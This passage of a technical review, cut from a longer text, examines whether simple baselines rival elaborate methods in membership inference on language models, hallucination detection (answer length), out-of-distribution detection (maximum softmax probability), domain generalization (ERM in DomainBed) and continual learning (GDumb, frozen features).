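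They also made a version in which they picked the members at random instead of matching them. The resulting differences helped some attacks and hurt others. On mathematical web pages, one simple attack's AUROC rose by 29 points and another's fell by 31. A flawed test can therefore also rank methods in the wrong order. Min-K%++, a refinement of Min-K%, had the best published result on WikiMIA, but on the matched texts it averaged 56%, while the original Min-K% averaged 66%. Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest attacks, tied for first. It compares how well the model predicts a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it.

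### Longer answers are more often wrong

A language model hallucinates when it gives a fluent answer that is false or that its sources don't support. Researchers have built many detectors for this. Semantic entropy, for example, has the model answer the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and treats disagreement as a warning. Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, compared such detectors with the length of the answer, which depends on neither the question nor the facts in the answer. These are average AUROCs over three sets of questions, with another language model judging which answers were wrong:

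| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how unlikely the model found its own answer) | 78.4% | 63.5% |
| Semantic entropy | 77.3% | 73.2% |
| Eigenscore (how much the model's activations vary between answers) | 74.7% | 69.4% |
| Length of one answer | 67.1% | 69.3% |
| Average length of several answers | 72.1% | 71.3% |
| Variation in length between answers | 75.1% | 61.0% |

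Length rivals some elaborate detectors. Eigenscore, for instance, correlated with length at more than 0.8 on both models. But semantic entropy beat all three length measures on both models. The best length measure also differed between the models, so a user would not have known in advance which to choose. And two of the three measures need several answers to each question, as semantic entropy does, so they save little computation.

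Janiak and colleagues found a more serious problem in how earlier researchers had decided which answers were wrong. Many had used ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. Long answers get low ROUGE scores even when correct, so detectors that respond to length looked better than they were. When Janiak and colleagues used the language-model judge instead, the AUROC of perplexity on one set of Mistral's answers fell from 85.2% to 58.4%. They call this a 45.9% drop, but they calculated it relative to the lower score. The drop from the original score is 31%.

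Unlike the dates in WikiMIA, answer length is a legitimate signal, because long answers really were wrong more often and anyone using a detector can measure length. The date of a Wikipedia page reveals nothing about whether a particular model trained on it, beyond what the training period already implies. It is still unclear whether elaborate detectors add anything to length.

In some settings, adding other signals to a simple baseline improves its predictions only a little. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested models that interpret chest X-rays. Response length alone predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 84.3%, and adding the model's confidence, the question type and the case category raised this only to 85.8%. On narrow questions with short answers, though, length was no better than guessing.

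*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 measures of a model's uncertainty. When a Llama model answered from supplied documents, answer length predicted hallucination better than all 46, with an AUROC of 75%. The model hallucinated in 27% of its shortest answers and 85% of its longest. To compare answers of similar length, the researchers then divided them into five groups by length. Within these groups, the AUROC for length averaged only 54% to 57%. Two measures based on the probabilities of the words still scored between 64% and 75% in every group of a Mistral model's answers, but they scored near or below 50% on two Llama models. So these two measures detected something other than length on the Mistral model and apparently nothing on the Llama models.

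*U-Space* (2026) reports a similar divide. With length controlled, the AUROC of length fell to 52.4%. Several established detectors also declined, and most of those that generate extra answers fell behind a measure of uncertainty that takes less compute. The paper's new detector lost only 1.8 points and remained the best. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) matches correct and hallucinated answers by length and checks the matching with a classifier that sees only length, which scored between 50% and 53%.

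*The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) used less computation, measuring how sure a model was of the first meaningful word (or part of a word) in its answer. This measure averaged an AUROC of 82.0%, compared with 79.3% for a method that checks whether ten further answers agree in meaning. Gabriel and Wang then tested whether their measure was just tracking length. On one set of questions, its small correlation with length almost vanished once they accounted for which answers were correct. On the other, a correlation of about −0.17 remained for two of the three models. The measure is therefore not simply a substitute for length, although length may contribute a little on the second set.

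### What a blind baseline leaves open

A strong blind baseline removes a piece of evidence for a method without providing evidence that it fails. Similarly, if the answers to an exam leak, high marks no longer show who knew the subject, but some of the students may have known it well. Das and colleagues were mostly careful about this distinction, writing that the attacks "may" be unable to extract real information about membership. To find out whether a method works, researchers have to test it again where the shortcut is unavailable.

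For membership inference, results on the new tests are mixed. The failures on Pythia fit an earlier result by Duan and colleagues, who also found attacks barely better than guessing on those models. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), Duan and colleagues attributed this to the models seeing a huge collection of text about once, and to many non-members being near-copies of members. Another possibility is that the attacks were too weak. In *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried a stronger kind, which compares the model with many reference models trained for the purpose. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can succeed, but left them out of their own benchmark because they require too much computation.

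Even attacks that take little compute work on some texts. Shi and colleagues looked separately at the eight attacks that did best overall on OLMo 2. On conversations used in the last stage of training, these attacks averaged an AUROC of 50%, the same as guessing. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, they averaged 88%, and Zlib reached 99% on the largest model. The blind classifier had scored only 52% on the arithmetic problems, so differences in vocabulary can't explain the attacks' success.

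## Why is maximum softmax probability still the yardstick for detecting unfamiliar inputs?

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the original baseline for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. A program that sorts photographs of animals will label a chest X-ray as an animal, because it can only output animal names, and a detector is supposed to warn the user that the input is unfamiliar. Researchers have proposed many detectors since 2016, but they still routinely compare new ones with MSP, which *SABRE* (2026) calls the earliest and "still most-cited" method of its kind.

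### From logits to a warning

A classifier computes a number called a logit for each class. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of class k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Suppose a classifier is trained to recognize only cats, dogs and airplanes, and gives a photograph the logits 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, so the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. MSP is the largest of these, 93.6%. If another photograph gets the logits 4, 3 and 3, its MSP is only 57.6%, and a detector with a threshold of 80% would flag it as unfamiliar. The method has no settings apart from the threshold, and it needs no extra training or examples of unfamiliar inputs.

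When Hendrycks and Gimpel used MSP to predict a classifier's mistakes, the AUROC ranged from 82% on film reviews to 97% on handwritten digits. These are some of the results for unfamiliar inputs:

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) | SUN (photographs of scenes) | 95% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Random noise | 90% |
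| MNIST | Printed characters | 85% |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 95% |
| Posts from 15 newsgroups | Posts from five other newsgroups | 75% |
| Newspaper text | Tweets | 80% |
| Newspaper text | Blogs | 61% |
| English speech | The same speech with airport noise | 99% |
| English speech | Chinese speech | 85% |

Hendrycks and Gimpel warned against reading MSP as a level of confidence. Their digit classifier gave random noise an average MSP of 91%. Detection still worked fairly well because real digits usually got even higher probabilities, and AUROC depends only on how the inputs are ranked.

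Hendrycks and Gimpel's second method added a part that reconstructs the input and another that scores how normal it is. This raised the average AUROC from 93% to 100% on digits, and from 80% to 97% on speech. However, they trained the scoring part on artificially distorted examples, so it used information that MSP did not.

The speech results also show a limit of MSP. Background noise more than doubled the error of one speech network, and MSP detected the noise almost perfectly. In another network, distortion raised the error rate only from 29.7% to 30.4%, and MSP's AUROC was as low as 68% for restaurant noise. MSP apparently responds to whether an input confuses the classifier, so it may miss unfamiliar inputs that don't.

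Hendrycks and Gimpel asked other researchers to test new methods on several kinds of data, because results on images might not carry over. They also advised researchers to compute MSP on their own classifiers instead of copying the published numbers. This is easy because any softmax classifier already produces the necessary probabilities. The advice helps explain why MSP has lasted, since recomputing the score keeps it from becoming a weaker comparison as classifiers improve, as an old published score would.

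### What the successors changed

Most of the direct successors are post-hoc scores, which researchers calculate from a classifier that they have already trained. Two of them use the logits without converting them to probabilities. The maximum logit is simply the largest one. The energy score, in its simplest form, is

energy score = log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, show how the three are related: the logarithm of MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. High logits for the other classes therefore lower MSP, raise the energy score and leave the maximum logit unchanged. In this example, a higher value of any score means that the photograph looks more familiar:

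| Logits for cat, dog and airplane | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 7, 6 | 93.6% | 10 | 10.07 |
| 4, 1, 0 | 93.6% | 4 | 4.07 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 57.6% | 4 | 4.55 |

MSP gives the first two photographs the same score, because adding 6 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If unfamiliar inputs tend to have low logits overall, MSP misses that difference. The energy score captures it, but ranks the third photograph as more familiar than the second, even though the classifier is much less sure what the third one shows. Shijo and colleagues compared the three scores on three ImageNet classifiers by how many unfamiliar images each score missed. MSP missed the fewest on one classifier, the energy score on another and the maximum logit on the third.

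Other successors use the network's internal activations. The nearest-neighbour method measures how far an input's activations are from those of the most similar training examples. ReAct, from 2021, clips unusually large activations before the network computes its logits, and researchers usually combine it with the energy score. ASH, from 2023, removes some activations and rescales the rest.

### Near and distant inputs

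By 2023 there were over a hundred papers on the problem, and their test data varied so much that readers could hardly compare them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, tested about 40 methods under common conditions. They divided unfamiliar inputs into near ones, which resemble the training classes, and far ones. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains photographs of other objects, and the far group includes digits, textures and scenes. ImageNet-1K is a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. These are the AUROCs for MSP and five successors:

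| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Maximum logit | 87.5% | 91.1% | 76.5% | 89.6% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

On near inputs, no post-hoc score beat MSP by more than about three points on either dataset. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the only one that beat MSP on near inputs was temperature scaling (dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax), which led by 0.35 points.

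MSP was clearly worse on the far inputs for ImageNet-1K. Its recovered share relative to ReAct is 81%, but it ranks a familiar image and a far image in the wrong order 14.8% of the time, compared with 6.3% for ReAct. A user who cares about such images has good reason to replace MSP. However, someone who chose ASH for its ImageNet results would score more than 12 points below MSP on CIFAR-10.

For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues assigned datasets to the near and far groups according to how well detectors did on them, so the lower scores on near inputs are partly a result of the grouping. They also used held-out unfamiliar images to tune the scores that have adjustable settings. This is better than tuning on the test images, as several earlier papers did, but it still gave those scores information that MSP can't use. For ImageNet-1K, the held-out images even came from the same collection as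 one of the far test sets.

### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

New scores still beat MSP, but often by only a few points. The following AUROCs are averages over each paper's sets of unfamiliar images:

| Comparison | MSP | ReAct | Best version of the new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*: CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 89.3% | 90.6% |
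| Shijo and colleagues: six ImageNet classifiers | 82.1% | 81.6% | 86.9% |
| Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*: four benchmarks | 84.4% | 86.3% | 87.9% |

Park and colleagues scored each input by how sharply the network's output curves around it. They also shrank each input's activations according to their overall size. On CIFAR-10, the basic version of their score beat maximum softmax probability (MSP) by 2.6 points. When they applied the same shrinking to MSP, the lead fell to less than half a point, and without shrinking, their score was slightly worse than MSP. On the 200-class ImageNet subset, shrinking MSP's activations cut the lead from 1.2 points to 0.3. Most of the basic version's advantage on these two datasets therefore came from the shrinking, which also works with MSP.

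The difference between near and far inputs has also persisted. *BootOOD* (2025) notes that post-hoc scores often stop improving when unfamiliar inputs resemble the training classes. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), SCALE, a newer method that also rescales activations, was the strongest general-purpose baseline on far inputs for ImageNet-1K, followed by ASH.

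ReAct's large lead in OpenOOD came from a single network, a ResNet-50. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 scores on 56 ResNet-50s trained in different ways. SCALE had the best average rank and MSP ranked low, but no score was best on every network. Several leading scores, including SCALE, ReAct and ASH, had their best or nearly their best results on the network with standard training. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that researchers had probably developed these scores on that network.

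They also found that MSP struggles with familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. MSP separated unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones with an AUROC of 90.7%, slightly better than the 89.1% for nearest neighbours. When the familiar images were misclassified, the AUROC fell to 67.7% for MSP but only to 84.0% for nearest neighbours. MSP often gives misclassified images low scores, so it confuses them with unfamiliar ones.

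That is a drawback for a biologist looking for new species, but not for a user who wants to withhold unreliable answers. MSP separated the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 84.8%, compared with 63.2% for nearest neighbours. *VOLTA* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which many methods that detect unfamiliar inputs better than MSP are worse at catching ordinary mistakes. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP for both tasks, so a comparison on only one leaves out part of its value.

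### Would a better classifier be enough?

Training a better classifier can also improve detection, even with a simple score. Vaze and colleagues reported in 2022 that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes also tended to be better at recognizing unknown ones. If better training causes the improvement, new scores may seem necessary partly because the classifiers are weak, much as the LSTM had looked outdated because researchers neglected to tune it.

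In a later study of 56 networks by Krumpl and colleagues, detection improved with accuracy only up to about 76%, the level of the standard version, and got slightly worse on average above that. Some techniques that raise accuracy, such as training on blends of two images, also make the largest logits of familiar and unfamiliar inputs more alike. Vaze and colleagues compared different network designs, while Krumpl and colleagues kept the design fixed, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

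Better training can also improve complex scoring methods more than simple ones. When Zhang and colleagues used a classifier trained on artificially varied images, MSP's AUROC on near inputs for ImageNet-1K rose by 1.5 points and ASH's by 4.0.

### The wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that MSP and its rivals share a flaw that no new formula can fix. They use MSP as an example partly because they consider it still highly competitive. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns whatever distinguishes the two. If an airplane has some of the features that indicate a cat, the classifier may confidently call it a cat. MSP measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose, and nearest-neighbour methods measure whether the activations are unusual, but neither measures whether the input came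 from a different source.

Li and colleagues showed that a classifier can be confident about unfamiliar inputs and unsure about familiar ones. They trained a small network on cars and trucks, then showed it dogs. It was as confident that the dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks, so no score based on its confidence could have separated the two. Classifiers are also often unsure how to label the many ImageNet photographs that show several objects. When Li and colleagues compared these familiar photographs with a set of unfamiliar ones, logit-based scores had an AUROC of only about 60%.

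Zhang and colleagues had found a related problem when they added blurred, restyled and newly collected pictures of known classes to the familiar ImageNet images. MSP's AUROC on near inputs fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other detectors they tested also lost more than ten points.

Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled familiar and unfamiliar examples to estimate the best result possible from a network's activations. Even with the largest network, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult test was below 95%. They call the remaining error irreducible, but a more flexible classifier might have separated some examples that the linear one couldn't. The car-and-truck experiment is also an extreme case, since a network trained on 1,000 classes has to learn many more features. Li and colleagues agree that training on more varied data helps, although it didn't remove the problem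 in their tests.

Their argument shows that MSP can fail completely, but not that it usually does. Confusion and unfamiliarity often occur together, as the AUROCs above 90% on some tests indicate. MSP's usefulness in a particular application depends on how often one occurs without the other, and a benchmark can measure that only for the unfamiliar inputs it contains.

A classifier trained with an additional class for "everything else" can still fail to reject unfamiliar inputs that don't resemble that class's training examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "everything else". It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often failed to reject hamsters and mice.

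## Does well-tuned ordinary training match methods built for new domains and continual learning?

A detector of unfamiliar inputs can only flag them, whereas researchers in domain generalization want a classifier to label them correctly. They train it on labelled examples from several domains, such as different hospitals or styles of drawing, and test it on a domain held out of training. This is harder than the domain adaptation that Daumé and Sun et al. studied, because the classifier trains without even unlabelled examples from the test domain.

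The ordinary approach is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which pools all the training data and ignores which domain each example came from. Training looks for the classifier f with the lowest average loss:

average loss = (1/n) × (ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ))

Here n is the number of pooled examples, x is an input, y is its correct label, and ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Many specialized methods minimize a sum instead:

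average loss + λ × penalty

The penalty is large if the network treats the training domains differently. In the version of CORAL for this problem, the penalty measures how much the means and covariances of the network's features differ between domains. The hyperparameter λ sets the penalty's strength, and with λ = 0 the method is ERM.

### A comparison under shared conditions

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a testbed called DomainBed to find out how much the specialized methods help. It contains seven image datasets:

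| Dataset | Content | What differs between domains |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Handwritten digits | How colour relates to the label |
| Rotated MNIST | Handwritten digits | Angle, from 0 to 75 degrees |
| VLCS | Photographs, 5 classes | The collection they came from |
| PACS | Pictures, 7 classes | Photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches |
| Office-Home | Pictures, 65 classes | Art, clip art, product pictures or photographs |
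| Terra Incognita | Wild animals, 10 classes | Location of the camera |
| DomainNet | Pictures, 345 classes | Six styles, including paintings and quick drawings |

The 2020 preprint compared ERM with eight specialized methods and required training 45,900 networks. The final 2021 version compared it with thirteen and required training 58,000. For each method and test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of hyperparameters. They repeated the whole study three times with new hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits, so their error estimates include variation from luck in tuning.

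Choosing among the 20 combinations is difficult, because the best classifier on familiar domains may not be the best on a new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three ways of choosing:

- Training-domain validation uses held-out examples from the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation hides each training domain in turn, trains on the others, and averages the accuracies on the hidden domains.
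- Test-domain validation uses examples from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included it for comparison but don't consider it a valid way to run a benchmark.

These are the average accuracies over the seven datasets, in percent:

| Method | Final version, training-domain | Final version, leave-one-domain-out | Final version, test-domain | Preprint, training-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 | 67.2 |
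| SagNet | 67.2 | 63.6 | 68.7 | – |
| Mixup | 66.7 | 63.8 | 69.0 | 67.1 |
| MLDG | 66.7 | 64.0 | 68.7 | 66.8 |
| **ERM** | **66.6** | **63.2** | **68.7** | **67.0** |
| MTL | 66.2 | 63.5 | 68.5 | – |
| DANN | 66.1 | 63.4 | 67.7 | 66.4 |
| ARM | 66.1 | 62.2 | 68.1 | – |
| RSC | 66.1 | 62.7 | 68.2 | – |
| C-DANN | 65.6 | 62.2 | 68.2 | 66.1 |
| VREx | 65.6 | 60.6 | 68.2 | – |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 | 66.0 |
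| Group DRO | 64.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| MMD | 63.3 | 60.7 | 66.9 | 66.8 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no method beat ERM by more than one point, however they chose the hyperparameters, but in their own results CORAL beat it by 1.8 points with leave-one-domain-out validation. They also reported that none of the improvements was statistically significant, but three repeats may be too few to detect a real difference of a point or two.

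The averages slightly understate CORAL's advantage, because most methods tied on the two digit datasets. With training-domain validation, CORAL beat ERM on all five of the other datasets, by an average of 1.3 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommended either ERM or CORAL. They also pointed out that most of the methods can match ERM because some settings, such as λ = 0, turn them into ERM.

How researchers chose hyperparameters often mattered more than which method they used. ERM's average ranged from 63.2% to 68.7% depending on that choice. A researcher could therefore report a gain of about two points that came only from tuning, by tuning a new method on the test domain and comparing it with an ERM tuned without that data. The effect was much larger on Colored MNIST. With test-domain validation, invariant risk minimization (IRM) scored 67.7% and ERM 57.8%. With training-domain validation,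 they scored 52.0% and 51.5%. IRM could find a better classifier, but researchers couldn't identify it without data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a method as incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its hyperparameters.

### Why ERM beat the published scores

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared ERM with the best scores in earlier papers. This table adds the scores ERM got with a smaller network, ResNet-18, which some of the earlier papers had used:

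| Dataset | Best earlier score | ERM with ResNet-50 | ERM with ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2% | 98.0% | – |
| VLCS | 75.9% | 77.5% | 75.8% |
| PACS | 87.8% | 85.5% | 79.1% |
| Office-Home | 65.5% | 66.5% | 60.0% |

ERM won by 0.3 points on average, but tuning was not the only reason. Across the five datasets that don't contain digits, replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 raised ERM's accuracy by 5.3 points. Augmentation (randomly cropping, flipping and recolouring the training images) added another 0.8 points with the larger network. With ResNet-18, ERM would have lost on all three datasets for which there is a score. For Rotated MNIST, the preprint also lists having more training digits as a likely cause of the gain.

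In the preprint, ERM had the best score on all four datasets. The RSC method then raised the PACS record from 84.5% to 87.8%, so the claim in the final version covers only the average. However, RSC scored only 85.2% on PACS in DomainBed. The original RSC experiments may have used more favourable tuning, or DomainBed's implementation may be weaker than the original.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledged that they had not refuted the earlier work, because the specialized methods might also improve with better networks and training. The comparison within DomainBed is better evidence because every method had the same network, augmentation and number of trials.

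### Better methods and a better baseline

*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (Sener and Koltun, 2023) suggests why penalties often fail to help. A classifier's error on a new domain is its error on the training domains plus the gap between the two. A penalty can shrink the gap but raise the training-domain error by more. In published results for WILDS, a benchmark of real differences between data sources, CORAL had a smaller gap than ERM on seven of nine problems, but ERM was more accurate on the new domains in seven of the nine.

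Sener and Koltun propose reducing the penalty only as far as this doesn't interfere with minimizing the average loss. They reported significant improvements when they applied this approach to three existing methods. The approach suits only problems where a single classifier can do well on all domains. It doesn't suit Colored MNIST, where a classifier has to give up a colour clue that works in training, which raises its training error.

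Other researchers stopped trying to make the domains look alike. SWAD averages a network's parameters over part of its training, DiWA averages the parameters of several separately trained networks, and MIRO keeps a network's features close to those it had before training on the new task. All three beat ERM on the five DomainBed datasets without digits. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, then improved the baseline and measured how much two of these methods still added:

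| Method | Built on ERM | Built on ERM++ |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline alone | 64.2% | 68.9% |
| With MIRO | 65.9% | 69.4% |
| With DiWA | 68.0% | 69.3% |

ERM++ also beat the best earlier combination in the comparison, MIRO with SWAD, which scored 68.1%. But ERM++ does more than tune ERM well: it trains for longer, starts from better weights, averages parameters during training, and finally retrains with the validation data included. Without that last step it scored 67.7%, slightly less than MIRO with SWAD. DiWA's gain probably shrank partly because ERM++ already averages parameters. Teterwak and colleagues therefore weakened the case for elaborate methods by adding a low-compute version of the parameter averaging that had made some of them work.

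Average accuracy can also hide whether a method achieves its purpose. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents a method meant to generalize to new domains with a chosen probability. The method beat ERM on average in DomainBed, but the thesis warns that comparing methods only by average accuracy can be misleading.

### Are the test domains really new?

Most networks in these comparisons start with weights learned from ImageNet's labelled photographs. If the test domain also consists of photographs, the network has already trained on similar images. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, checked how much this matters by freezing a pretrained network and training only its last layer. If the network learns most of what it needs from the training domains, training all the layers should work much better than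 training only the last.

On Office-Home, the frozen network averaged 67.9% and the fully trained one 65.5%. Only CORAL, Mixup and SagNet had scored higher than 67.9% on that dataset in DomainBed. On the sketches in PACS, which look least like ImageNet photographs, the frozen network scored 45.9% and the fully trained one 77.1%. So pretraining explains much of the success on some test domains but much less on others.

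Yu and colleagues recommended pretraining without labels, because full training then beat training a single layer on Office-Home too, by 57.3% to 43.4%. This reversal is weaker evidence of a leak than the original result was, because features learned without labels may be harder for a single layer to use.

The problem grew when researchers switched to CLIP, a type of network trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues trained one CLIP network on 57 million natural images and another on a random web sample of the same size. Both did about equally well on natural images. On sketches, paintings and other renditions, the network trained on natural images scored 17.8% and the one trained on the web sample scored 39.6%. Most of the second network's success on renditions therefore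 depended on having seen renditions in training. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that training CLIP on more diverse domains can still help it with domains absent from its training data.

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, tested CLIP on the same five datasets as ERM++. They divided the images by how strongly CLIP had associated each one with its correct label before any further training:

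| Method | All images | Strong association | Weak association |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with no further training | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| ERM with parameter averaging | 73.6% | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes the test domain | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

In tests by Teterwak and colleagues, ordinary training (ERM) made CLIP worse on average, apparently because the network lost useful features. CLIPood, which keeps the network close to its original state, beat ERM by more than 12 points. Parameter averaging alone recovered about two-thirds of that lead. The tests used the settings each method's inventors recommended, without a new search for better ones, so they don't show that CLIPood would beat a well-tuned ERM by as much.

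They concluded that current methods mainly exploit what CLIP has already learned, since all of them did much worse on images with weak associations. But CLIPood still led ERM by 10 points on those images, so its advantage isn't limited to images that CLIP had already learned well.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), remains competitive with methods built for new domains. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) describes ERM as hard to beat and suggests that giving the classifier information about the test domain at prediction time is more promising. In *Acoustic domain shift in spoken language identification* (2026), neither MMD nor DANN, two methods that match features between domains, consistently beat ERM at identifying the spoken language. Using test-domain data to choose settings also helped little, unlike on Colored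 MNIST.

*A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports 384 training runs of a method that rescales a network's features. The method had no advantage over ordinary training by empirical risk minimization (ERM), and its estimated accuracy was lower on all four datasets. The paper limits this conclusion to the implementation tested and does not extend it to the broader family of methods that inspired it.

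Researchers also continue to report gains over ordinary training (ERM). *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports that its method beat ERM on three DomainBed datasets. However, its ERM baseline averaged only 62.2% on PACS, compared with 79.1% for the fully trained ResNet-18 in DomainBed. When the researchers trained the whole network and tested it on PACS photographs, their method scored 95.0% and ERM scored 95.1%. Photographs are the easiest domain in PACS, so the two might still differ on sketches or cartoons.

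Researchers still use DomainBed's rules, although its ranking of methods has not lasted. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), for example, chooses its settings using only held-out data from the training domains.

### GDumb and the problem of forgetting

In continual learning, the training data arrive in sequence and the program usually can't keep them all, whereas in domain generalization they are all available at once. A network that trains on new classes tends to lose its ability to recognize old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. For example, if a network learns the ten digits in pairs, starting with 0 and 1 and ending with 8 and 9, ordinary training leaves it with about 19% accuracy on all ten, roughly what it would get by recognizing only the last pair.

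Researchers have tried to prevent forgetting by penalizing changes to important parameters, reserving parts of the network for old tasks, or mixing stored examples into later training. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania (2020), in *GDumb*, kept the stored examples and dropped everything else. GDumb works in two steps:

1. It stores examples as they arrive, up to a fixed limit, and keeps the classes balanced. When the memory is full and an example arrives from an underrepresented class, GDumb deletes a random example from the largest class.
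2. When somebody asks for predictions, it trains a new network from scratch on the stored examples alone.

With room for 500 examples, GDumb would hold about 250 of each digit after the first pair and 50 of each after the last. It cannot forget in the usual sense, because no network survives from one stage to the next. Prabhu and colleagues used the same training settings almost everywhere and did no tuning. These are some of their results:

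| Test | Stored examples | Best competing method | GDumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits in pairs | 500 | 87.9% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-10 in pairs of classes | 200 | 29.8% | 35.0% |
| CIFAR-10 in pairs of classes | 1,000 | 49.3% | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-10 without sharp boundaries between tasks | 500 | 29.6% | 45.8% |
| Photographed house numbers (SVHN) | 4,400 | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks | 2,000 | 63.8% | 45.2% |
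| CIFAR-100, 50 classes and then one at a time | 1,000 to 2,000 | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-100, with each test image's task revealed | Up to 1,105 | 68.5% | 60.3% |

GDumb did best in the first four tests, where competing methods could use each new example only once unless they stored it. On CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks, the competing methods could go through all of a task's data repeatedly before moving on, while GDumb learned only from the examples stored in its memory and finished almost 19 points behind. The results are strong evidence against the methods in the first four tests, but they don't show that continual-learning methods are generally useless.

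GDumb's training recipe may also have helped it. The recipe included CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one image into another, on every dataset except MNIST. On another dataset, TinyImageNet, GDumb used a different network from its competitors, and Prabhu and colleagues cautioned that the gains might not carry over to the competitors' networks.

One can object that GDumb sidesteps the problem, because it doesn't update what it has learned. A robot that constantly needs predictions would have to retrain its network repeatedly. Prabhu and colleagues reported a training time of 60 seconds, compared with 105 seconds for ordinary sequential training, but the robot would need those 60 seconds every time it retrained. GDumb also can't be used if privacy rules forbid storing examples. Prabhu and colleagues agreed that it does not solve continual learning in general.

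The objection matters less if GDumb is used to test other methods. It resembles a blind baseline, since it ignores every example that isn't in memory. If a method with the same memory also learns from the rest of the data and still scores lower, its way of carrying knowledge forward has not been shown to help. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 stored examples, a user would have got better results by discarding the old network and training a new one on those examples.

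### Freezing the features

Another way to avoid forgetting is not to train the network at all. A nearest-mean classifier passes each image through a frozen network, averages the resulting features for each class, and assigns a new image to the class with the closest average. It doesn't need to store images, because it can update an average as each example arrives:

new mean = old mean + (new features − old mean) / number of examples so far

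Learning a new class leaves the averages for all other classes unchanged. Accuracy can still fall as classes accumulate, but only because the classifier has more classes that it can mistake for one another. With a pretrained transformer as the frozen network, this classifier scored 88.5% on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, outperforming most continual-learning methods that started from the same network.

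Like the frozen network's result on Office-Home, this result is hard to interpret because pretraining may have taught the network most of what it needed before the first task began, leaving the continual-learning methods little to add. A more extreme baseline avoids this problem by replacing the pretrained network with a fixed random transformation of the image. It sees each example once and stores none, so it also works where GDumb has too little memory. Its random features still beat those learned by continually trained deep networks on many benchmarks, possibly because networks in these tests often get too few updates to learn good features. The result may therefore not hold where networks can train for longer.

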